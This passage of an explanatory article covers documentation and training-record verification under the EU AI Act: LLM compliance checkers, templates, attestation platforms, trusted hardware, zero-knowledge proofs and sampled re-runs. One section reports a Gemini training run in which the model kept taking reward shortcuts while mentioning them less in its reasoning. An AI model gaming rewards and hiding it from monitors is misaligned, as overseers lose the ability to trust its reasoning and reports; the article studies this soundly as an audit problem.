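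|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 1 | 0 | 113 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 58 | 30 | 66 |
| DoXpert | 48 | 4 | 118 |
| Answering "yes" every time | 0 | 0 | 114 |

ChatGPT 3.5 was useless for finding gaps. Its answer about installation instructions was that the document covered them well but did not explicitly mention them. ChatGPT 4 found the most gaps but raised many false alarms, and it missed an EU declaration of conformity that was in the file. DoXpert was the best compromise, although it once treated general fairness scores as accuracy figures for specific groups.

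DoXpert's agreement with the experts was high, but answering "yes" every time would have done almost as well. The experts found 16 gaps in the final files, and DoXpert found only five of them. This is partly because the researchers had used DoXpert to revise the files, so most of the remaining gaps were ones it had already missed. A company that relies on one checker will also be left mostly with gaps that the checker misses.

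The experts also disagreed with each other on 35 of the 130 answers, mostly about how much detail is enough. According to one file, a dedicated team of data scientists had developed the system. Most of the experts did not think this identified the people responsible, but one did.

The bigger problem is that all these tools check whether a statement is present, not whether it is true. When DoXpert found no assessment of human oversight in the credit file, the researchers added paragraphs describing several layers of oversight, and DoXpert changed its answer to yes. The credit system was a prototype based on tutorials, and the paper does not mention anyone who oversaw it.

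Later models are much better at judging the text itself. In Marino and colleagues' test, ten models rated how well each of the 120 excerpts complied with one article of the AI Act. On a five-point scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score was within one point of the median expert's for all but seven excerpts. Weaker models often scored excerpts too high, and o3 mini gave a higher score than the median expert for 54 percent of them. The systems were fictional, so the test could not measure whether a model can detect when a file misdescribes a real system.

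### Templates and checklists

Small companies have the most to gain from cheaper documentation. Młodawski and Wolniak's *Lightweight AI Governance (LAIG) Framework for SMEs* cites an estimate of €216,000 to €319,000 for the first year of compliance at a 50-person company with one AI system. Marino and colleagues cite €7,500 per system for the compliance assessment.

One approach is to give teams better templates. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) provides free ones for datasets, models and whole applications. The application document refers to the other two, so each team writes only about its own work and nobody has to copy information between documents. Each saved version stays fixed, so an auditor can see what the file contained on a given date.

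The researchers filled in the templates for a dataset of skin tones, a model that outlines people in photographs, and a safety system for construction sites. In the model's document, they reported that the outlines are less accurate for some body shapes. A pipeline can calculate that difference, but only after someone thinks to test for body shape.

Lucaj and colleagues also revised the templates after interviews with 15 people, most of them technical staff in companies. Those without legal training mostly did not know what the AI Act requires them to document, and two did not see why they should record training settings. Several worried that the templates were too long. Lucaj and colleagues concluded that developers would record information mainly if software generated it while they coded. The interviews are good evidence of what developers will tolerate, but the paper reports no conformity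 assessment that used the templates, so it does not show whether an assessor would accept the resulting documentation.

Młodawski and Wolniak put the whole file into Git, next to the code. A developer first fills in a short form about the system's purpose, data and users. A language model drafts the text for each part of Annex IV and inserts the word VERIFY wherever its confidence is low. An expert corrects the draft, removes these markers and approves the text. Before each release, a script checks that every Annex IV item is either complete or has a one-sentence explanation of why it does not apply, and that no marker remains. If the check fails, it blocks the release.

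This makes it hard to forget an item, and the Git history shows who approved each change. But the markers depend on the model's confidence, so any statement it fabricates with high confidence goes unmarked. The script also cannot detect whether the expert checked a statement or just deleted the marker.

Młodawski and Wolniak have tried the framework only on an imaginary case, in which a credit-scoring company with 40 employees produces a 17-page file. They plan real trials later. They consider the framework best suited to low- and moderate-risk systems, which do not need an Annex IV file. For high-risk systems, they recommend it as preparation for more rigorous work.

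### Linking each statement to its source

Files also go out of date. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens at the French bank BNP Paribas. Engineers test a language model and bring a slide with the scores to a meeting, and someone writes the release document afterwards. If the engineers repeat the tests, the document may no longer match the latest run. In one meeting, a reviewer asked which tests had produced a score of 0.50 for whether a model discloses that it is an AI. Someone had to search a 209-line log for the ten responses behind the score.

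The VERA dashboard links each score to the tests behind it and to examples of the model's answers. Every exported document identifies the run it came from. In a trial, ten people answered factual questions about a finished evaluation. They took an average of 30 seconds with the dashboard, compared with 56 with the raw files, and got more answers right. The participants were mostly research staff, and all of them used the two methods in the same order, so practice may explain some of the difference.

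The same method would work for a technical file. In the recruitment example, the sentence reporting 84.2 percent accuracy would link to test report 05ad and checkpoint e6b8. When the company retrains the model, a program could find all the sentences that still link to the old checkpoint and send them to someone for review. Without the links, a person would have to reread the whole file after each retraining.

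A link helps only if it leads to the right source. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a card for OpenAI's speech recognition model whisper-large-v3, it stated that the model splits sound into 80 frequency bands and cited the research paper. The model's configuration file gives 128. The citation was accurate, but the paper probably describes an earlier version of the model, so it is safer to link technical values to the files that the software loads. Toma and colleagues found that papers influenced the generated cards most and configuration files hardly at all, so a language model may need explicit instructions to prefer the configuration.

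Some statements have no run or file to support them. VERA cannot measure five of the 18 requirements it covers. It sends two of these, including explainability, to named reviewers, and people make declarations about the other three on a form attached to the run. A technical file could handle the intended purpose or the acceptance of a remaining risk the same way, recording who made the decision, when, and for which version of the system.

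## How can an outsider check that a training record is true?

The developer writes both the technical file and test report 05ad, so linking a sentence in the file to the report helps an auditor only if the report is genuine. Suppose the company with the recruitment model buys 3,000 more applications from a data broker and adds them to its training file. After training on the enlarged file, it enters the hash of the original, 2c90, in the record for run 412. The auditor hashes the archived original, gets 2c90 and finds nothing wrong. The match shows that the archived file is unchanged, but not that the company trained the model on it.

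The company's own signature is no evidence that the record is true, because a company willing to falsify the record would also sign it. Chaining the entries together helps a little. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, use a training ledger in which each entry contains the hash of the one before, so altering an old entry breaks every later link. If an outsider holds a copy of the latest hash, the company cannot rewrite earlier entries two years later to suit an investigation. It can still enter false information when it first makes an entry. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their ledger protects the record but does not prove that the training behind it was correct.

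An outsider needs evidence the company could not have faked by typing in a false value. This evidence can come from a separate platform that runs the training, a processor that certifies which program it is running, a mathematical proof, or repeating part of the training run.

### A platform that observes the training

Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, present a training service meant to be independent of the developer. They suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back it. The developer hands over the inputs and gets back a trained model with a signed AI bill of materials. A job goes through six steps:

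1. An engineer submits a starting model, a dataset and settings, such as the number of epochs, through a restricted interface.
2. A scheduler assigns the job to a worker, a program that downloads the files and trains the model in an isolated software environment. The engineer cannot log in to this environment or run code in it.
3. The worker records the settings, the software environment and the use of computing resources.
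4. When training ends, it hashes every input and output, including the dataset, the starting model, the trained model, the metrics and the logs.
5. It writes these hashes into an attestation, a signed statement that a given step took given inputs and produced given outputs. The format comes from in-toto, a framework for securing software supply chains.
6. It generates and signs the bill of materials, which refers to the attestation, and uploads everything to storage that only the platform can write to.

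Anyone can then use the platform's public key to confirm that both documents are unaltered, or compare a single file with its recorded hash. The company with the 3,000 extra applications could no longer enter 2c90 as the hash, because the platform computes the hash from the file it trains on.

Recording takes very little time. On a computer with one consumer graphics card, the platform created the record in just under 0.4 seconds, whether training had lasted 13 seconds (5 epochs) or 231 seconds (100 epochs). That is 3 percent of the shortest run and 0.2 percent of the longest. Larger files would take longer because the platform has to read them in full to hash them. At one gigabyte per second, 40 terabytes of web text would take about 11 hours, which is short compared with the weeks it takes to train a large model.

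A bigger drawback is that the platform accepts only approved workflows. These currently cover classification and regression (predicting categories and numbers) on tables and images with TensorFlow, a common training library. Vandendriessche and colleagues exclude custom code because an engineer who could run it on the worker could also falsify the record. A team that uses another library or its own training program would have to wait for the operator to vet it.

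Outsiders have to trust the operator, its software and the one key that signs every record. The researchers describe the system as a proof of concept that is not ready for production. They also admit that biased or poisoned data (data that someone has manipulated to change the model's behaviour) will pass if the file is in a valid format. For example, the system would sign the record whether the file contained ten years of discriminatory hiring decisions or ten years of fair ones. Similarly, if the engineers had already trained the starting model elsewhere, the record would identify the model's file but contain nothing about that earlier training.

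### Hardware that certifies its own program

A company unwilling to send job applications to someone else's platform could instead train on a machine with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that can prove to outsiders which program it ran. The processor hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash, called a "measurement", with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. In principle, even the machine's owner cannot alter the program while it runs.

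*Atlas* (2025), by Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, applies this to a whole pipeline. The pipeline's code runs in protected areas of Intel or AMD processors, whose measurements cover the hardware, firmware and software. A separate service verifies the resulting records on behalf of the model's users.

Atlas stores its records in Merkle trees. To build one, a program hashes each item, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any item changes the root. To show that one application is among the 40,000 in its training file, the company would need to disclose only that application and 16 hashes, because 16 rounds of pairing reduce 40,000 hashes to one. When one pipeline builds on another, Atlas includes the earlier pipeline's root in the later one's tree. A bank that fine-tunes a supplier's model could therefore connect its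 own records to the supplier's, if the supplier also used Atlas.

*Laminator* (2024), by Duddu, Gunn and Asokan, uses the same kind of hardware to certify individual facts about a model and collects them in "property cards". For the recruitment model, a card could certify that a test program measured 84.2 percent for checkpoint e6b8 on file 81f7. The verifier receives the signed facts and the chip maker's certificates. The prototype runs on Intel's SGX, but the design would also work on other hardware.

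A measurement proves that a program with a certain hash ran. Somebody still has to read that program and confirm, for example, that it hashes the same file it trains on. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, argue that trusted hardware alone cannot settle disputes about which data a developer used. That is right if nobody has checked the program, but too pessimistic if an independent expert has confirmed that it hashes its inputs. Even then, the hardware cannot show that the data is accurate. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, give the example of a program that fetches a weather report. A trusted computer can guarantee that the report came from a particular website, but not that the report is correct.

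According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), this approach is faster than mathematical proof but requires trust in the chip maker and in the design of the protected area. Vandendriessche and colleagues object to its cost, its dependence on particular hardware, and the history of security flaws in SGX and TDX, Intel's two versions of the technology. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) doubt that existing AI chips would withstand attack by a well-resourced state. A recruitment company is a much weaker adversary, so for most audits under the AI Act the chips' security is a smaller worry than the need for someone to vet the program.

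### Proving the computation mathematically

A cryptographic proof lets an outsider check a computation without trusting whoever ran it or the machine it ran on. The method starts with a commitment, which is a short fingerprint of the data. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, say a commitment must be binding, so that the company cannot later claim it stood for different data, and hiding, so that nobody can work out the data from it. An ordinary hash is binding but not always hiding. If a file contains only the word "hired" or "rejected", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. Xu and colleagues prevent this by adding a random number before hashing.

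In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For training, the statement is that a committed model resulted from running a declared procedure on a committed dataset. Software rewrites the procedure as a very large set of equations that connect the data, the old parameters, every intermediate result and the new parameters. The company commits to these numbers. The verifier then sends random challenges instead of checking each equation, and the equations are structured so that a false value will very likely cause the company's answers to fail the verifier's checks. A common technique called sumcheck reduces a claim about the sum of a billion terms to about 30 short exchanges.

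*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-stage system called ZkAudit. In the first stage, the company publishes a commitment to each training example and uses a public source of random numbers to fix the order of training, so that it cannot choose an order that suits it. It then trains the model and publishes a proof for each batch of examples, along with a commitment to the finished parameters. In the second stage, an outsider proposes a test, such as whether the training set contains anything similar to a certain photograph. The company runs the test on the committed data and publishes the answer with a proof that it ran the test correctly.

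The company with the 3,000 extra applications could not prove the training unless it included them in its commitment. Without seeing the rest of the data, an illustrator could find out whether a company had trained on a particular drawing. The company reveals the model's architecture but does not have to reveal its parameters.

Verifying a proof takes about a hundredth of a second, but producing one for a single training step on one image took between 48 and 328 seconds. That time roughly doubled whenever the researchers doubled the numerical precision. At the highest precision, one pass through the 1,020 flower photographs in one of their datasets would take almost four days on a single machine. The researchers estimate that, with smaller models and other settings, a company could prove training for as little as $282 and stay within one percentage point of normal accuracy. Checking all 1,020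 photographs for similarity to a copyright holder's image cost $108. These prices are low for an audit, but they apply to small image models.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit does not detect poisoned data. Its proof also begins with the finished training set, after engineers have cleaned and transformed the raw data. Balan and colleagues found that existing pipelines could not fully verify that earlier work. If an engineer wrongly removed 300 applications before the company made its commitment, the proof would still be valid.

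### Why training costs so much more to prove than answers

Developers can also use zero-knowledge proofs for inference, which means running a finished model to produce answers. This would help a company like the Italian bank, which may have access to its supplier's models only over the internet and so have no file to hash. The supplier could commit to the model's parameters once and then prove that each answer came from that model. The bank would know that the supplier had not switched to a cheaper version, but it would learn nothing about how the supplier had trained the model.

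The table gives proving times for different systems, reported by Xia and colleagues and by Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) in *zkLLMPoT*. The times come from different machines and methods, so they allow only a rough comparison.

| What the proof covers | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over a 2,048-token prompt | Language model, 13 billion parameters | About 13 minutes |
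| One step of fine-tuning with LoRA | Language models, 3 to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes |
| One iteration of full training | VGG-11, an image-recognition network | About 15 minutes |

LoRA is a fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original parameters unchanged, so each step takes less computation to prove. Even so, the proof takes about a thousand times as long as the step. At four minutes per proof, a modest fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps would need almost 28 days of proving for about 40 minutes of training. When Xia and colleagues measured the LoRA system themselves, checking the proofs took 14 to 31 percent as long as producing them.

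Proofs of training take a lot of computation and memory for several reasons. AI chips are fast because they calculate with short, approximate numbers of 8 or 16 bits, whereas many proof systems use exact numbers about 256 bits long. The proof must also account for every intermediate value. For one LoRA step on a model with 7 billion parameters, the proof software allocated about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total and had to process the model layer by layer to fit on one GPU. A proof of training must also cover the backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, and the change itself, and all of these steps repeat thousands or millions of times.

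Proofs of inference have advanced much further. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a version of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, whose answers can come with proofs, though producing the proofs is still slow. Xia and colleagues also list Attestable, a company that reports proving 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model, about as fast as many chatbots generate text.

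Akgül and colleagues report 17 to 31 seconds per LoRA step, with a final proof that takes under a fifth of a second to check. Xia and colleagues list the model's size as not reported, so it is hard to tell how good these times are. The system by Akgül and colleagues would also let a company prove that it had kept within a quota for each data source, which would be useful where a licence limits how much of a collection the company may use.

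Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving how the trained model performs instead of how it was trained. The developer commits to a finished checkpoint before the auditor chooses the test texts, so nobody can adjust the model to suit the test. The developer then proves the model's score on those texts without revealing its parameters. The computation needed for the proof does not depend on how long training lasted. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times cover the main operations, which the researchers measured separately.

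For the recruitment model, such a proof could confirm an accuracy figure on the auditor's own set of applications, but not any of the company's claims about its training data, the main subject of Article 10 of the AI Act.

### Repeating part of the run

A company could release its data, settings and parameters so that anyone could repeat the training, but this would reveal its secrets, and an auditor would need as much computing power as the developer. Proof-of-Learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, reduces the computation the auditor has to do. The developer saves checkpoints throughout training and records the data and settings used between them. The auditor picks a few of these intervals, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the results with the checkpoints the developer saved.

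Early schemes of this kind proved unreliable. They were also impractical for large models because the developer had to keep saving large amounts of parameter data (Liu and Sharma, 2026, *Training Witnesses*). One copy of a model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*). A large computing cluster can easily hold the 81 terabytes needed for copies from 100 consecutive steps, but a training run can have millions of steps.

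Comparing the results is also difficult, because the order of additions varies between runs, and this changes the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, then rounds 100.8 to 101. Exchanging results between GPUs can also change the order.

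Engineers can force a fixed order, but this reduces speed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report a slowdown of 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a language model with 7 billion parameters on eight GPUs. For tensor parallelism, in which several GPUs share the work of each layer, existing settings that fix the order cut the speed of communication between GPUs by 64 to 89 percent.

Otherwise, the verifier has to allow a tolerance. To set it, the verifier can repeat the same honest step many times, on every type of processor it might use, and note the largest difference between results. The tolerance has to be larger than this difference, or honest companies will fail, and smaller than the effect of any change worth catching. Rounding differences accumulate, so the tolerance can be tighter for short intervals than for long ones.

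A common rule has two parts:

allowed difference = absolute tolerance + relative tolerance × size of the recorded value

In one of their tests, Liu and Sharma used an absolute tolerance of 0.00000001 and a relative tolerance of 0.00001. A recorded value of 0.5 can then differ by up to about 0.000005, so 0.500004 passes and 0.50001 fails. The absolute tolerance matters for values close to zero, where the relative tolerance allows almost no difference.

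Tolerances do not work with hashes, because even the smallest difference in the input produces a different hash. Xu and colleagues round each parameter to eight decimal places before hashing. This removes most of the differences, but two nearly equal values can still round to different numbers. For example, 0.1234567849 becomes 0.12345678 and 0.1234567851 becomes 0.12345679. In a model with billions of parameters, this is almost certain to happen to at least one of them.

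The verifier also needs a place to repeat the work. Scher and Thiergart discuss whether countries could check each other's declared training by re-running part of it. They conclude that this needs a data centre both sides trust not to leak secrets, which they call "a tall order". *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes drawing random samples from records the developer has already committed to and repeating that work on computers with no network connection. A national authority inspecting a recruitment company has a simpler task, since it could repeat a small model's training on the company's premises or on a machine of its own.

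### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma move the spot checks into the training run. Their software repeats a random sample of steps immediately after they happen, using the same hardware and compiled program. This avoids rounding differences between machines and the need to keep every checkpoint. The verifier later checks a record of these repetitions and does not have to train anything.

This record is called a training witness certificate. It opens with the time, a random number that the recording software generates for that run, and hashes of the initial parameters and of the training program. The software also enters hashes of itself. Each training step then adds the following entries:

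- fingerprints of the model's parameters and of the optimizer's state (the running averages that help to set the size of each adjustment) before the step;
- hashes of the batch of data;
- the same two fingerprints after the step;
- a random draw that decides whether the software will repeat the step;
- the outcome, if it does.

The draw that decides whether the software checks a step depends on a hash of the earlier entries, so the developer has to commit to the step before learning the result. Each entry also contains the previous entry's hash and a signature from a key that the software uses once and then replaces. The parameters at the end of one step must match those at the start of the next, so the developer cannot insert an unrecorded step between them. The verifier counts an abandoned run as a failure, so a developer cannot keep restarting until the draws are favourable.

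The software multiplies each table of parameters by a fixed set of random numbers and hashes the much smaller result, because hashing billions of parameters at every step would be slow. If someone changes only a few parameters, the hash will almost certainly change. To keep it the same, they would have to change many parameters at once, which further spot checks on individual values would probably catch.

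**Finding a text in the certificate.** The software hashes every overlapping stretch of text with a fixed length. If that length is 50 tokens, an 800-token article has 751 stretches. A newspaper could compute the same hashes for its article and look for them in the certificate. In a membership query, the verifier checks whether the run used a text, which can reveal undeclared training on test questions. In an exclusion query, the verifier checks that the run did not use a text, which can expose a developer who falsely claims to have left it out. The developer does not have to publish the other texts. However, the method finds only exact matches, so it would miss a paraphrase or translation of the article.

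A verifier can check more when the developer discloses more. If the training data and the model are both open, Liu and Sharma's method protects against both undeclared additions and false claims that a text was left out. If the developer publishes only the finished model, the method protects only against undeclared additions.

Liu and Sharma replaced, added and removed training text while the software repeated 1 percent of the training steps. They report near-certain detection of any amount of altered text that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. They also tried to change the behaviour of an honestly trained model with 100 million parameters without changing its fingerprint. The fingerprint revealed the change in every altered version they report.

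The detection rates depend on how many steps a change affects. If the software repeats a share *p* of the steps at random, the chance of repeating at least one of *k* false steps is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a verifier repeats 1 percent of the training steps, the chance of catching a single false step is 1 percent. The chance of catching at least one rises to 63 percent with 100 false steps and 95 percent with 300. The changes in the experiments were spread evenly over the run and therefore affected many steps. A change confined to a few steps would be much harder to find at the same sampling rate, so a verifier concerned about such changes would need to ask for more repetitions.

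Liu and Sharma found that recording made training a 2-billion-parameter model at most 19 percent slower and used at most 11 percent more memory. They split the model across two GPUs, so some of the recording could happen while the GPUs waited for each other. The verifier needs only one ordinary processor core and a fixed amount of memory, because it can read the certificate piece by piece.

The main weakness is that the program that signs the certificate runs on the developer's own machine. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and make what they call an engineering assumption, that the developer cannot copy, change or imitate it. Their mathematical argument also allows for a version that proves its own work cryptographically, but they used the disguised program because it is faster. They assume the developer fully controls the training script, data, memory and storage, but has only an ordinary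 user's rights. A company normally has administrator rights on its own computers and may have years to study the program. Running the program in a trusted execution environment would replace the engineering assumption with trust in a chip maker.

The verifier must also have the model's initial parameters and trust the makers of the software, who hold the key that all the signatures depend on. The method suits researchers who want to show that they did not train on the test questions, and Liu and Sharma run a public leaderboard for this purpose. A regulator would have good reason to want stronger protection for the signing program.

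### How the methods compare

| Method | What an outsider can confirm | Who or what the outsider must trust | Cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observing platform (AIBoMGen) | The model came from these files and settings | The platform's operator | About 0.4 seconds per run; approved workflows only | Small models on one graphics card |
| Trusted hardware (Atlas, Laminator) | A known program ran on these inputs | The chip maker and whoever vetted the program | Special processors, but little time compared with a proof | Prototypes |
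| Proof of training (ZkAudit) | The training followed the declared procedure on the committed data | Standard cryptography | 48 to 328 seconds per image and step | Small image and recommendation models |
| Proof of fine-tuning (LoRA) | A step followed the declared procedure | Standard cryptography | About 1,000 times the length of the step | Single steps, up to 13 billion parameters |
| Proof of results (zkLLMPoT) | The model's score on texts the auditor chose | Standard cryptography | 131 seconds at 13 billion parameters | Main operations, up to 13 billion parameters |
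| Sampled record (Training Witnesses) | The run very probably used the declared program and data | The signing program and its makers | Up to 19 percent more training time | Up to 2 billion parameters |
| Partial re-run by an outsider | The sampled steps give the same result within a tolerance | Whoever repeats the work and sees the data | The computing time for the sample | Mostly proposals for large models |

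None of these tests covers the complete training of a current large model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that no technical means existed to check what leading developers claim about their training runs. Training Witnesses has since reached 2 billion parameters, but the largest open models have around a trillion. Its speed tests covered 100 million tokens of training, while a large model may use 10 trillion or more. Only proofs of inference have reached a model of current size, DeepSeek-V3, and they do not cover its training.

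Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues believe large-scale verification is possible. They propose combining commitments made before training, devices that record traffic between computers, and zero-knowledge proofs of randomly chosen steps. For a $100 million training run, they estimate the developer would pay an extra $2 million to $10 million, not counting the cost of the proofs. They have not built the system, expect a working version to take about three years, and list 13 unsolved problems.

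Many high-risk systems are much smaller than large language models. A recruitment model that learns from 40,000 rows could train on an observing platform within minutes, and its provider could probably afford a cryptographic proof as well. But a provider that builds such a system on a large language model can prove only its own part of the training.

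## What do true and complete training records still leave unshown?

An outsider with good grounds to trust a training record can use it to answer some questions that no test of the finished model can answer. But even an accurate and complete record leaves other questions open, including most of what a customer wants to know before using a system.

### Facts that a test of the model would miss

A model's answers show almost nothing about how much computation went into training it, yet that amount has legal consequences. The AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations as carrying systemic risk, a threshold that Kumar and Manning (2025) discuss in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*.

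Companies seldom publish how many operations a training run took, so outsiders estimate it. Vladimir Nesov, a writer on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that the initial training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, or 50,000 high-end chips' worth. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, then wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates had typically been too high, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations. In a reply to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Nesov halved the guess to about 25,000 chips' worth by changing the assumed number format, chip efficiency and amount of training text per parameter. Many combinations of such assumptions fit the public facts, and only the company's records can show which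 is right.

Kaplan gave an upper limit, without the underlying records. The legal threshold is ten times lower than that limit, so a model that fits Kaplan's description could be above or below the threshold. The total also depends on which computation is counted. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pre-training, the long first stage on general text, accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training computation when the EU drafted the Act. Developers now also use a good deal of computation on later stages and on generating synthetic data, and the rules often leave this out. An exact count for the main run can therefore be far below the total used to produce the model.

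A training record can also explain behaviour that people would misread from a test alone. In reinforcement learning, the stage in which software rewards a model for good answers, a model sometimes finds a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. Mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61 percent, but the model still took shortcuts, and the share that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

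Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26 percent. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

An evaluator who read only the reasoning would have taken the 61 percent fall for progress. One who examined the solutions might have noticed the shortcuts, but not why the model mentioned them less, which was because of what the grading software received during training. Because the penalty was an accident, a file of the intended settings might not have recorded it, and the team would have needed a log of the text that the software actually graded. This was a small run and not part of any released model, so the percentages may not apply to other runs.

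### Wording a claim so that records can settle it

Companies rarely publish raw records. They make statements about them, such as "no patient records were used", and an auditor must work out which records would prove the statement right or wrong. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proposes a method for this. The paper is about the actions of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email, but the method also applies fairly well to training.

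An auditable claim, as they define it, names a policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it with the writer of each, and a rule for deciding. The company and the auditor fix all of this before anyone reads a record. The audit then ends in one of three verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action broke the policy.
- **Supported:** the records cover every action, and each one complied.
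- **Undecidable:** a record that the verdict needs is missing, and the auditor names it.

In their invented example, a firm states that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The auditable version of this claim covers only emails with attachments sent in March, and it requires a permission from the firm's authorisation server that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. For one email, a user clicked a confirmation in the chat window, but the server's complete log contains no permission, so that email alone contradicts the claim. For another, the server's log for that hour was lost during a storage migration, so nobody can tell whether a permission existed. Reporting a violation for this email would be an error, although losing the log is a separate failing.

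For a training claim, imagine a company that fine-tunes a language model to summarise doctors' notes and tells hospitals that it used no patient records. The company could restate the claim like this:

| Element | Auditable version of "no patient records were used" |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Data policy, version 2: no text from the files of a hospital or doctor, even with the names removed |
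| Scope | Every file that a fine-tuning run for release 1.0 read between January and June 2026; the base model is excluded |
| Records and writers | List of input files with hashes (an independent training platform); delivery notes (the data suppliers); archived files (the company) |
| Decision rule | One patient's text contradicts the claim; support requires a list that covers every run and a checked source for every file |

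The company promises much less in the new version than in the original sentence. A hospital reading the original might have assumed that the base model was not trained on patient records either, which the company has no way of knowing. The exclusion is awkward for the sales department, but from it the hospital can learn what to ask the base model's supplier.

Suppose the auditor finds a discharge letter in one of the files, and the hospital that wrote it confirms it is genuine. If the platform's list shows that a run read the file, the claim is contradicted, even if other records are missing. If the company instead hands over its own list of twelve clean files, the claim is undecidable, because the list would look the same if the company had left out a thirteenth. The platform's list could support the claim if every run had to go through the platform and the auditor traced each file to its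 source. If the company has deleted one file and kept only its hash, the claim is undecidable again.

Whether training records show compliance can also depend on the policy's wording. Some of the twelve files may contain synthetic notes written by another model, which may itself have been trained on real notes. Whether the synthetic notes count as text "from the files of a hospital" depends on what the policy means, which can't be determined from the logs. Zhao and colleagues likewise exclude rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information", from what records can establish.

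The paper includes no test of the method, and its example contains no real data. Training claims might prove undecidable so often that companies see little point in using the method. Still, writing down the four elements takes little effort, and it exposes a vague claim before an auditor spends a week on the logs.

### An unaltered log can still have gaps

Hashes, signatures and chained entries protect the integrity of records, meaning that nobody has altered the recorded entries. Companies sometimes present these methods as if they also guaranteed completeness, meaning that everything that should have been recorded was.

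Zhao and colleagues prove that a log alone cannot show that nothing was left out of it. They compare two possible histories. In the first, an agent sends two emails, both with permission, and logs both. In the second, it also sends a third email without permission and doesn't log it. The two logs are identical and have the same valid signatures, so any rule that uses only the log must return the same verdict on the claim that every email had permission. "Supported" would be wrong for the second history, and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first. Distinguishing the two requires a record from another source, such as the mail gateway.

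The proof assumes that the outside record is accurate and beyond the company's control. These are strong assumptions, but the auditor would only be worse off without them. Zhao and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Dai and colleagues planted 28 omissions and false entries in the log that an agent's own software kept. Chained hashes flagged none, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

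Financial auditors have long tested records for truth and completeness separately. To check that recorded events happened, they start from the books and look for outside evidence. To check that nothing is missing, they start from outside documents and look for matching entries in the books. An auditor of training data can do the same with invoices. If a data broker's accounts show a sale of 3,000 job applications to the recruitment company, and no training record mentions them, the auditor has found a purchase that the company's own log could not reveal. The invoice doesn't prove that any model learned from the applications, but the auditor now knows to ask for records of how the company used them.

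### One pass in twenty runs

A record can be true and complete for one run and still mislead, because teams train many versions of a model and keep the best. Suppose a recruitment model must score at least 80 percent of test applications correctly, but its accuracy over all the applications it might receive is 78 percent. On a test file of 700 applications, such a model would pass by chance about one time in ten.

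If the company trains twenty models like this, each with its own test file, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9 multiplied by itself twenty times. The chance of at least one pass is therefore

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

| Independent runs | Chance of at least one lucky pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 50 | 99.5% |

Suppose a company does twenty training runs and puts only the one that passed in its technical file. The data hash, settings and score are all correct, and an independent platform may have signed them, but the record of that run doesn't show that the other nineteen took place.

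The pass is also much weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a sound model passes nine times in ten and a flawed one passes one time in ten. If the company tests once, a sound model is nine times as likely to pass, so the auditor learns a good deal from a pass. With up to twenty attempts, the company will almost certainly get a pass if its models are sound, but it will also get one 88 percent of the time if they are flawed. A pass is then only about 1.14 times as likely if the models are sound, so the auditor learns almost nothing from it.

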